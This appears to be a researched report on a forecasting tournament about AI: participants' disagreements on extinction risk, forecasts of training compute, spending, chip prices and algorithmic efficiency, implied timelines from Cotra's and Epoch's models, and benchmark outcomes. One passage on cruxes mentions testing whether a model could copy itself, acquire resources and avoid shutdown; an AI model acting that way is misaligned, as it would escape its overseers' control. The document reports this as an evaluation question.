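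Many participants didn't think the other side was well informed, so they had little reason to defer to it when its arguments were hard to judge. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and guessed that the experts would beat random guessing, "but maybe not by a large margin". A participant with the opposite view of AI complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. One team referred to a "lack of real experts" in its rationale and concluded that forecasters should give less weight to people who expected AGI soon.

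These impressions were partly unfair. FRI says its experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, and McCluskey acknowledges that he met only a small fraction of the participants. But a forecaster who met no one she regarded as an authority had no one to defer to. She had to judge the arguments herself, and the evidence behind them was ambiguous.

Better evidence about AI's current abilities might not have helped. FRI found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030. McCluskey inferred that much of the dispute was about whether rising scores are signs of increasingly general intelligence or the result of tuning systems for narrow tasks. His impression was that the most general AI system had overtaken about 10% of human cognition by 2022, up from under 1% a decade earlier, but he admitted that he couldn't turn this into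 solid evidence.

### A second attempt with more time

FRI tested the engagement explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, which *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls an adversarial collaboration. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists, whom FRI expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They debated in a moderated forum, held one-to-one video calls with opponents every two weeks, and looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts of catastrophe.

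The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited government and public responses to AI rather than their opponents' arguments. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer by 2030 would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. This projection does not measure how much the debate achieved.

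The two sides hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They may still have disagreed about when in the century this would happen, and they disagreed widely about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the long delay sceptics expected between powerful AI and AI that displaces humans among the topics that need more research.

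Rosenberg and colleagues consider it unlikely that misunderstanding was the main problem, because each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments, but they allow that real understanding may take more than that. Their lists of arguments suggest that the concerned participants missed one of the sceptics' points. Several sceptics argued that 2100 was too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, and one wrote that AGI would be harder and take longer than experts think. When the concerned participants summarised the sceptics' case, they included the difficulty of killing everyone, the lack of real-world evidence and humanity's ability to control dangerous technologies, but not the argument that dangerous AI would take longer to arrive.

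## What did they forecast about compute, and what happened?

Four tournament questions were about the computing power behind AI: the size of the largest training run, the money spent on it, the price of chips, and the efficiency of algorithms. The superforecasters expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022, the year the superforecasters made that forecast. The superforecasters also expected chips in 2024 to give less computing per dollar than the best chips of 2023. Their forecast of progress in algorithms also looks slow. On the evidence so far, neither group overestimated progress on any of these questions.

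Those verdicts are based on outside estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 summary of resolved questions gives outcomes for AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, but not for compute.

Forecasts on spending, chip prices and efficiency came from 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts. Only five or six of the experts specialised in AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute pools experts from every field, and "the experts" below means all of them.

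### Spending on the largest experiment

FRI asked how much someone would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Unreleased models counted. If no authoritative source gave a figure, a panel of experts would decide.

The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, with a 90% interval from $10 million to $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million. For later years, the superforecasters' figures rise slowly:

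| By the end of | Superforecasters' median | Superforecasters' 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $35 million | $70 million |
| 2030 | $100 million | $250 million |
| 2050 | about $300 million | about $1 billion |

The 2050 figures in the table are calculated backwards from FRI's results. FRI assumed a constant growth rate between the 2024 and 2050 medians and found that spending would double every 8.4 years, which is growth of 2^(1/8.4) − 1, or about 9% a year. Over 26 years, spending would double just over three times, from $35 million to about $300 million.

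The superforecasters' median forecast nearly triples between 2024 and 2030, growing by about 19% a year. It then takes 20 years to triple again, growing by less than 6% a year. The superforecasters seem to have expected a few years of moderate growth followed by something close to a plateau.

Hadshar also calculated growth rates from the low and high ends of each group's intervals. They run from 6.4% to 11% a year for the superforecasters and from 5.7% to 19.5% for the experts. Epoch's model, which extrapolates past trends, uses 34% to 91%. The experts' fastest rate was well below the slowest rate Epoch considered likely.

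Training costs passed the superforecasters' 2024 median of $35 million almost at once. GPT-4's cost was estimated at $50 million, and Epoch used $60 million as the cost of the largest reasonable training run in 2023. FRI described the forecast as already inaccurate in July 2023, 17 months before its deadline. The forecast could not become correct later, because the question was about the largest amount spent up to a given date, which can only rise.

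Both estimates are still within the superforecasters' interval, and the experts' median equals the 2023 figure. The experts therefore forecast the level of spending fairly well, but expected it a year later than it happened.

Extrapolating the $60 million by one more year at Epoch's growth rates gives a rough figure of $80 million to $115 million for the end of 2024. If that is right, both medians were too low, and the outcome was above the top of the superforecasters' interval. This is only an extrapolation, but OpenAI's expansion makes rapid growth plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. That capacity serves all of OpenAI's work, including answering users' questions, so we can't infer the cost of any single run from it.

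### How the accounting changes the miss

There are two common ways to price a training run. The amortised cost spreads the purchase price of the chips over their working life and counts only the share the run uses. The cloud rental price is what a customer would pay to rent the same chips for the same hours, so it also covers the owner's profit and the time when the chips sit idle.

Whether a run's cost is above or below the superforecasters' median for 2024 can depend on how the cost is calculated. Suppose a run uses 20,000 chips for three months. If each chip costs $12,000 and lasts three years, the chips cost $240 million in total and the run uses a twelfth of their life, so its amortised hardware cost is $20 million, comfortably below the median. Renting the chips at $1.20 an hour each would cost about $53 million, well above it.

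Discounts make a similar difference. Cotra revised her price estimates in 2022 partly because big companies pay only a third to a half of the public rental price for computing. The $50 million estimate for GPT-4 is only about 1.4 times the $35 million forecast, so whether GPT-4 beat the forecast could depend on which price is used. Halving the extrapolated figures for 2024 would still leave them above $35 million, but no longer above the superforecasters' interval.

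A forecaster who had the wrong kind of cost in mind for 2024 would still have had no reason to expect growth as slow as 9%. The growth rate is roughly the same with rental prices or amortised costs, as long as every run is measured in the same way.

### Kokotajlo's criticism and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had reviewed FRI's comparison with Cotra's model, said he was baffled that the forecasts were so bad. He wrote that even the most aggressive forecasters expected the largest run to cost $70 million in 2025 and only $140 million by 2032, and asked whether they had heard of Microsoft's investments in OpenAI.

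Kokotajlo later corrected the numbers and apologised after Josh Rosenberg of FRI pointed out a mistake. Kokotajlo had started from the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 and applied a doubling time of more than six years. Hadshar had calculated that doubling time by assuming constant growth, and the forecasters had never stated it. Their actual 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million. The same assumption also understates their median for 2030. Constant growth from $35 million gives $57 million, but the superforecasters said $100 million.

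Kokotajlo thought his criticism was overblown but basically correct. He considered $250 million too low for a forecast at the extreme end. He also pointed out that the median for 2030 was not far above the cost of a run completed before the participants made their forecasts.

Another commenter replied that the participants were writing before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's biggest investment in OpenAI, and before any serious information about GPT-4 was public, so their forecasts were low, though not ridiculous. But Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing, and this was public knowledge. That half-billion had to cover much more than one experiment, so it doesn't refute a forecast about a single run. Still, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that a single run in 2030 would cost more than half that much.

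### Why they expected spending to grow so little

One team's rationale describes two forecasting methods. Forecasters with lower estimates, including the team's median forecaster, took the cost of existing projects and applied a modest multiplier. Those with higher estimates followed Cotra and asked how far spending could rise if AI continued to prove valuable, looking at technology companies' budgets and the share of national income that governments had spent on past megaprojects.

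The first method depends on its starting point, which was poor. One team wrote that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, noting that AlphaZero (DeepMind's game-playing system of 2017) and PaLM (Google's language model of 2022) had cost about the same. Multiplying $10 million by three or four gives the superforecasters' median for 2024.

Several teams also argued that growth in spending couldn't last. An influential 2018 OpenAI analysis had found that the compute cost of the largest runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. One team calculated that, at that rate, a single experiment would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' entire budgets. It added that the trend had already failed, because GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, while the trend implied a cost of at least $200 million for a run in 2021.

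The team was right that tenfold growth couldn't continue, but growth could slow a great deal and still be far above 9%. Later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months, or fourfold growth each year. Spending could have grown much more slowly than that and still exceeded the forecasts.

Other arguments for low spending came from the news of 2022. Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team thought funding might no longer be easy to get. Another team wondered whether the recent spending had been researchers showing off, and whether companies would soon spend more sensibly.

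Some teams expected developers to run short of text. DeepMind's work on its language model Chinchilla had suggested that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would not have enough data to train on properly. One team concluded that developers would build smaller models and use less compute in the near term, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. But a smaller model doesn't necessarily mean less compute, because developers can train it for longer if they have more text.

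Some forecasters thought that after 2030, cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growing size of AI systems, so costs would level off or even fall. One team suggested that developers might train many separate parts and combine them, which would keep each experiment small even if total spending rose. It also noted a general reluctance to run experiments for more than a few months, which might limit what one experiment could cost.

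The arguments for higher spending were less detailed but have held up better. Teams cited competition among rich companies, revenue from useful products, and the chance of a national or international project like the Manhattan Project. One forecaster gave astronomical figures because AI might cause explosive economic growth and so pay for its own development.

Forecasters also gave little thought to models that companies had trained but not released. Cotra had guessed that the most expensive unreleased run might be two to eight times as large as the biggest public one. Applying that factor to the superforecasters' median would have raised it to between $70 million and $280 million. FRI couldn't tell whether the forecasters disagreed with her, overlooked the possibility or misunderstood the criteria. Its full report on the tournament suggests some misunderstanding, since it lists the secrecy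 of expensive experiments among the arguments for *lower* forecasts, even though secret experiments could only raise the answer under the criteria.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, so a forecaster who looked only at public releases would have missed the most expensive model.

Debate seems to have made the experts' spending forecasts less accurate. According to FRI's full report, the experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion. The superforecasters raised theirs, but by less. Some of the change may reflect experts dropping out. The two groups did move closer together on this question, but mostly because the experts' forecasts moved away from the actual result.

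### The price of computing

FRI asked forecasters to predict the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one GFLOPS on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and one GFLOPS is a billion FLOP per second. Forecasters had to use a chip's retail price when it first went on sale.

To compare the answers with other estimates, FRI converted them into the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. In a conversion like this, a hypothetical chip that costs $5,000 and runs at 100,000 GFLOPS costs five cents per GFLOPS. If the chip lasts three years, or about 95 million seconds, each GFLOPS performs 9.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for those five cents, which is about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. If it lasts six years, the result doubles.

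The superforecasters' median for 2024 converts to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a 90% interval from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Epoch estimated that the best graphics chips in 2023 provided 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, six times the median and almost three times the top of the interval.

Part of this gap could come from different definitions. The result depends on how long a chip lasts and how precise the numbers it uses are, since chips can do more operations per second on less precise numbers. Cotra's forecast of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2025 was much closer to Epoch's estimate, but she allowed for the discounts that big companies get, while the tournament asked about retail prices. FRI thinks this would explain most of the difference between her forecast and the superforecasters'.

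The rationales give better evidence that something had gone wrong. One team wrote that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and that its forecast was therefore faulty for every date and percentile. Many forecasters had relied on the Wikipedia article that FRI cited in the question's description. The article was out of date when they read it, and even after an update it left out specialised AI hardware such as Nvidia's H100. As a result, some forecasters predicted higher prices for 2024 than chips had already reached. The team whose rationale described this problem considered the question easy and wrote that everybody should have given similar answers by extending the current price slightly.

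The forecast of how quickly prices would fall looks more reasonable. The superforecasters' medians imply that the price of computing halves every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, with a range from 2.6 to 7.5 years. Epoch found that the best graphics chips were improving tenfold per decade, which means halving every three years and is within that range. By 2050, however, prices would fall about 80-fold at the superforecasters' pace and 400-fold at Epoch's.

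Teams that expected slower falls pointed to physical limits on chip manufacturing, the slowdown since 2010, and the possibility of war over Taiwan. One team considered a catastrophe that would send people back to mechanical computers or pen and paper, but gave such disasters only about a 5% chance and so thought they should affect only the 95th percentile. Teams that expected faster falls hoped that optical or quantum computing would bring a sudden drop, or thought that progress would return to its older, quicker pace. No one can judge most of these arguments yet, because they concern the decades after 2030.

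### Training efficiency

Developers can also get more from the same chips by improving their algorithms. FRI asked how much more efficiently someone could train an image classifier by the end of 2024 and 2030, compared with AlexNet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, was much better than earlier methods at recognizing pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. An efficiency factor of 10 means that a newer method matches AlexNet's accuracy with a tenth of the training compute.

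The participants had an obvious trend to work from. The OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had retrained leading image classifiers and counted the operations needed to match AlexNet. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet originally had, and the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

One team extended this trend to a factor of 382 by the end of 2024 and 9,768 by the end of 2030. The team presented this calculation as the basis for high forecasts, but it was conservative. The last measurement was from May 2019, yet the team counted only four years of progress up to 2024. Counting from May 2019 gives a factor of about 900 by the end of 2024.

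The superforecasters expected a slightly slower pace than the historical one. Their medians for 2024 and 2030 imply that the compute requirement halves every 1.6 years, with a range of 1.5 to 3.4 years. The experts' range was 1.3 to 2 years. FRI notes that this was the only input on which the superforecasters were more aggressive than Cotra, but she was estimating progress towards transformative AI, which she expected to be slower than progress on a single well-defined task.

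In December 2022, shortly after the tournament closed, Epoch published an analysis of past progress that put the halving time at nine months. From 2024 to 2030, efficiency would improve about 13-fold at the superforecasters' pace and 256-fold at Epoch's. If Epoch's trend continued, the superforecasters' forecast was much too low, and so was the top of the experts' range.

But Epoch's figure describes progress before the forecasts closed, so it isn't an outcome for 2024. A direct answer would require someone to train a modern classifier to AlexNet's level with as little compute as possible. Participants questioned whether anyone would do this. One team noticed that OpenAI's public leaderboard for this measure had received no submissions, and another said that developers were more interested in building very large models than efficient ones. A third wrote that image classifiers might soon be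 so good that there would be no incentive to improve them, and concluded that stagnation was as plausible as exponential growth. Those who gave low forecasts for these reasons may prove right about the leaderboard, even if algorithms in general improved quickly.

### The size of the largest run

The remaining question was about the most compute that anyone would use in a single AI experiment. FRI's comparisons with the models by Cotra and Epoch instead use the forecasts of spending, prices and efficiency. The spending and price forecasts imply a size for the largest run, because its total compute is the money spent multiplied by the FLOP that each dollar buys. The table shows the results for the superforecasters' medians if chip prices fall at a steady rate.

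| By the end of | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Implied compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $35 million | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2030 | $100 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 2050 | $300 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |

These totals combine group medians, so they may not match what anyone in the tournament believed, and errors in the price data affect them too. They are also too high if they were calculated as though chips always run at full speed, since Cotra estimated that developers get only a third to a half of that speed.

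The implied figure for 2024 was low, but perhaps not absurdly so. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over four times the implied figure. Grok-3 came out two months after the deadline, but some of its training probably took place in 2024, since a run of that size takes a while.

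The growth that participants expected is much harder to defend. In the table, compute increases about eightfold between 2024 and 2030, or about 40% a year. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five every year since 2010. At that rate, it would increase at least 4,000-fold in six years. Participants had good reasons to doubt that such growth would last until 2030, but their forecasts could only be right if that rate ended almost immediately.

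Training compute was still growing in 2025, and Epoch AI projected ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If so, the superforecasters' implied figure for the world's largest run in 2030 would be fairly ordinary for a model that year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, which is about 12 times the superforecasters' implied figure for 2050. Developers might not attempt a run that large, since they would have to be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in expanding AI.

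## What arrival dates do the compute forecasts imply?

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model gives a median date for transformative AI (TAI) of about 2080 or 2090 when it uses the superforecasters' answers about spending, chip prices and algorithms. Cotra's own median was 2050 when she published the model in 2020. A similar model from Epoch gives 2065 with the superforecasters' answers and 2036 with Epoch's. The superforecasters' answers lead to later dates mainly because they expected spending on training to grow slowly. But both models need an estimate of how much compute TAI would take, which the tournament's questions did not cover, and changing that estimate can move the date by decades.

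TAI has Cotra's meaning here, AI with an effect as profound as the Industrial Revolution, except where the end-of-tournament survey comes in.

### How the biological anchors model works

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. On that view, the arrival date depends on when a developer can buy more compute than TAI requires.

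Nobody knows how much compute TAI requires, so Cotra based six guesses on biology. One is the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another is all the computation that animals' brains performed over the course of evolution. A third uses the amount of information in the human genome. The other three start from the brain's computing power and assume that the AI must learn from tasks lasting anywhere from seconds to years. Cotra gave these last three 65% of the weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all her guesses were too low. The weighted guesses form a probability distribution over the compute needed with 2020 methods.

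The compute a developer can afford equals its spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar. In the superforecasters' median forecasts, spending doubles every 8.4 years and the price per FLOP halves every 4.1 years, so affordable compute grows nearly 700-fold, from about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 to 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2050.

Better algorithms then reduce the requirement. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years would cut it about 78,000-fold between 2024 and 2050, but the version of the model that FRI used caps the total reduction at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the biological guess. For each year, the model calculates the probability that the remaining requirement is within a developer's budget.

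The model's output differs somewhat from the probability of TAI. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra expected the model to overstate the chance of TAI in the first few years, when developers might have the compute but lack data or regulatory approval. She expected it to understate the chance in the long run, because researchers might have found a different route to TAI. She was inclined to use the output as a rough guide to TAI only for 10 to 50 years ahead, or about 2030 to 2070.

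### The dates it gives

The Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's distribution of requirements and replaced her figures for spending, prices and algorithms with the superforecasters'.

| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | 2080 or 2090 |
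| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | 2065 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |

Two Forecasting Research Institute posts give different median dates for transformative AI based on the superforecasters' forecasts. Hadshar gives about 2080, and the institute's companion post, published three days later, gives about 2090. The later date fits the model's other outputs better, because the model gives a 35% chance by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a straight line between those figures crosses 50% in 2088. Both dates fall after the period for which Cotra trusted the model, in years when she thought it would understate the chance of transformative AI.

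The most aggressive inputs combine the cheapest chips, the highest spending and the fastest algorithmic progress from the ends of the group's intervals, and the most conservative inputs combine the opposite ends. FRI treats the resulting range as a 90% interval for the median estimate. If errors in the three inputs are largely independent, this range overstates the uncertainty they cause, since all three would rarely be extreme in the same direction. It is much too narrow as a range for the date of TAI, because the compute requirements are the same in both cases.

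The experts' answers produced similar results, except at the aggressive end, where they implied a 51% chance by 2050. They were the only tournament inputs that produced a higher probability than Cotra's own.

### What moves the date

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, growth in spending accounts for more of the difference from Cotra's results than any other input, and falling chip prices account for most of the rest. Cotra assumed that spending would double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that by 2025 a company would have spent $1 billion on a training run and would be motivated by the prospect of building TAI, and she estimated that such a company might spend $100 billion on a project's final training run in 2040. After that, she expected growth to slow as spending approached 1% of the largest economy's output, roughly the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

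Cotra also expected chip prices to halve every 2.5 years, partly because she counted on chips designed for machine learning and on new technologies such as optical computing. She considered her price forecasts for the years after 2040 especially unreliable.

A simplified calculation shows how much each input matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the model has to cover twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which suggests a requirement of about 10³⁵ FLOP. If better algorithms can reduce this 1,000-fold and no further, affordable compute has to grow from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 10³² FLOP, about four-million-fold, which takes 60 years at the superforecasters' rates.

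| Inputs | Year in which the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters' medians | 2085 |
| With Epoch's 2023 estimates of spending and prices as the starting point | 2076 |
| With prices halving every 2.5 years | 2067 |
| With spending doubling every 2.5 years | 2059 |
| With both of Cotra's rates | 2052 |
| Superforecasters' medians, but a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP | 2040 |

The simplified calculation gives dates close to the full model's for both the superforecasters' medians and Cotra's rates, so it seems to include most of what affects the date. Faster growth in spending brings the date forward by 26 years, and a lower requirement brings it forward by 45.

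The implied arrival dates changed surprisingly little when FRI lengthened the superforecasters' halving time for algorithmic progress from 1.6 to 2.72 years, to allow for slower progress towards TAI than on image recognition. This is probably because total gains are limited. A 1,000-fold gain would be complete by about 2041 at the faster pace and 2052 at the slower one, in both cases decades before the median arrival date.

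### Epoch's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, released in May 2023, also compares required compute with affordable compute, but derives the requirement from language models instead of brains. It uses a scaling law to estimate how closely a model's predictions will match real text, given the model's size and the amount of training data. The closer the match, the more of the model's writing a judge must read to tell it apart from a human expert's. Epoch estimated the compute needed for a model to go undetected over roughly the length of a scientific paper, reasoning that AI able to do scientific work of that quality would probably be transformative.

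Epoch calls this a soft upper bound because developers may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human writing, so it shifted its estimates downwards. The size of the shift is a judgement, as is the estimate, from a poll of Epoch's staff, that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal one.

Hadshar entered the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into the model:

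| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 23–58% | 41–70% | 62–347% |
| TAI by 2050 | 38% | 49% | 70% |
| TAI by 2100 | 66% | 74% | 80% |
| Median date for TAI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

(Epoch's ranges are 80% intervals, and the tournament's run from the groups' 5th to 95th percentiles. The outputs vary slightly from run to run, so Hadshar averaged five runs.)

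Spending growth was again the main reason for the later dates, but here algorithmic progress mattered almost as much. The superforecasters' date is 15 to 25 years earlier than in Cotra's model. One likely reason is that Hadshar kept Epoch's hardware figures, because the tournament's question on chip prices didn't match Epoch's hardware input.

Epoch has since changed its own date too. In October 2023 it revised its assumptions about growth in spending and algorithms, after deciding that the trend across all significant training runs was a better guide than the trend for the very largest. The latest version gives a median of 2029 and a 57% chance of TAI by 2030. Epoch says these figures are an extrapolation of past trends, not its authors' overall views.

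### Why these are not the superforecasters' own dates

The superforecasters never said how much compute TAI would need, and their discussions led FRI to think they were unlikely to accept Cotra's assumptions. FRI also had to turn their forecasts of spending and prices for 2024 and 2050 into growth rates that last until 2100, and apply their forecast about image classifiers, which ended in 2030, to TAI for the rest of the century.

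When FRI surveyed the superforecasters about TAI directly, they gave it a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070. Cotra's model gives 35% with their inputs, and Epoch's gives 53%. The survey's threshold of 15% economic growth explains part of the difference, since reaching it takes much more than an affordable training run. But if such growth could only come from TAI as Cotra's model describes it, the superforecasters would have to think that affordable compute had only about a one in nine chance of producing it by 2070. More likely, they didn't think about the question in these terms.

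The forecast inputs may also depend on how much compute TAI is assumed to require. A commenter on Hadshar's comparison pointed out that forecasters who thought TAI needed much less compute would probably have predicted higher spending, since companies would have more reason to pay for it. Combining the superforecasters' low spending forecasts with a low compute requirement could therefore describe a scenario that none of them expected.

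### What the outcomes change

Epoch's estimates for 2023 imply that about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was already affordable that year, ten times the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024. Correcting only this starting point makes the date in the simplified calculation nine years earlier. Growth rates matter more, and training compute has so far grown much faster than the superforecasters' answers imply. Unless that growth slows sharply, Cotra's model no longer supports a date as late as 2080, even with her own distribution of compute requirements.

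Cotra's inputs were also too conservative. Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared them with later data from Epoch. Her figures for spending and chip prices were fairly close, but she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch's estimate was 200%. This input did the most to make her date too late. She had relied mainly on the same study of image classifiers that the tournament's participants used, and then assumed slower progress for TAI. The superforecasters' halving time implies an improvement of 54% a year, which is closer to Epoch's estimate but still far too low.

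Growth in effective compute combines the different rates, counting both the extra computation and the better use of it. The superforecasters' medians imply that effective compute doubles each year. Cotra's inputs imply 3.6-fold annual growth, and Epoch's data imply 10.7-fold. If nothing limited growth, a ten-billion-fold increase would take about 34 years at the superforecasters' rate, 18 at Cotra's and 10 at Epoch's. Crox entered Epoch's figures into a successor to Cotra's model, by the researcher Tom Davidson, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research. Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

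In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI to 2040. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

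None of this settles how much compute TAI needs. Kokotajlo considers this requirement by far the most important input. He said that replacing Cotra's distribution for it with one he found reasonable would give a median of around 2030, even with her other inputs unchanged. A distribution more extreme than hers could make the date arbitrarily late.

Cotra estimated how efficient AI was compared with the brain by looking at how other machines compare with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. More recently, David Schneider-Joseph argued in a comment reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. The model counts algorithmic progress from a particular year, so the choice of year changes the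 result. If someone had made the same estimate in 2000 and halved it every two years, the requirement would have been 1,000 times lower by 2020.

Astral Codex Ten argues that disputes over the individual biological guesses hardly matter, because the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. This is a good response to complaints about the evolution guess, but it doesn't address an error in the comparison with the brain, which would shift several guesses in the same direction.

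How much an error in the compute requirement matters depends on how fast compute grows. An error of a factor of 100,000 moves the date by about five years at Epoch's growth rate, but can move it by more than 40 at the superforecasters' rates. If rapid growth continues, the disputed requirement matters much less than it seemed to in 2022. If spending reaches its limit before TAI arrives, the requirement could again determine whether TAI is years or decades away. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends using the model to set rough bounds on the date, while accepting most of the specific criticisms he had heard.

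The failed compute forecasts are weaker evidence against the dates the superforecasters gave directly. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives little weight to their timelines, partly because their compute forecasts were "very wrong". That is a fair reason to doubt how well they understood the industry. But even with their low compute figures, Cotra's model gave a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. The superforecasters answered 3.75%, so something other than compute must explain most of their scepticism.

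## How did the forecasts on benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad turn out?

Four of the questions that had resolved by 2025 were about what AI systems could do, and on all four the systems did better than the typical participant expected. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI domain experts 8.6%. The forecasts for the other three questions, which were on benchmarks, missed by less, and the result on one of them, a reading test, was close to the middle of the experts' forecasts.

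### What the benchmarks test

MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, each with one exact answer. An invented example in the same style is "How many positive integers below 1,000 have digits that add up to 4?" The answer is 15. Someone who knows the right counting method can find it in a minute, but others may try to list the numbers and miss a few. When the benchmark's creators tested people on it, a computer science doctoral student who didn't much like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%.

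MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, at levels from high school to professional exams. A question in its style might ask which change makes haemoglobin release oxygen more readily: a lower temperature, a higher pH, more carbon dioxide (the correct answer), or less of a compound called 2,3-BPG. The questions are hard mostly because they require factual knowledge, so a person who knows medicine may be unable to answer the law questions.

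QuALITY tests whether a system has understood a text of several thousand words, often a science fiction story. A question might be "Why does the captain lie to the crew about the fuel?", with four possible reasons that all mention things from the story. Searching for the word "fuel" wouldn't be enough to answer it. When QuALITY came out in late 2021, its creators' best model answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.5% for people and 25% for random guessing.

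### MATH

While the tournament was under way in the summer of 2022, Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical and scientific text, raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50.3%. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, examines how the tournament's participants reacted. Steinhardt had commissioned his own forecasts on the same benchmark.

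The tournament asked forecasters to predict the best score in 2024 and in 2030. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, so they were almost certain that two more years of work would add less than five points to a score Google had already reached. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, but acknowledges that they may have run short of time. The AI experts' first forecasts were higher, perhaps because the experts had heard about Minerva before submitting them.

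The superforecasters had raised their forecasts a good deal by the final stage. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest, where forecasters had predicted a score of 12.7% for mid-2022 and the actual score was 50.3%, as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Although months of argument about AGI had changed few people's minds, this published score led people to change their forecasts, probably because nobody could dispute what it meant for the question.

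The AI experts' final median forecast for accuracy on the MATH dataset in 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was somewhat lower. By June 2023, OpenAI had reached 69.6% with a version of GPT-4 that it had trained further on mathematics. Metaculus' question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved on 1 January 2025 at 94.8%, a score OpenAI had reported for o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

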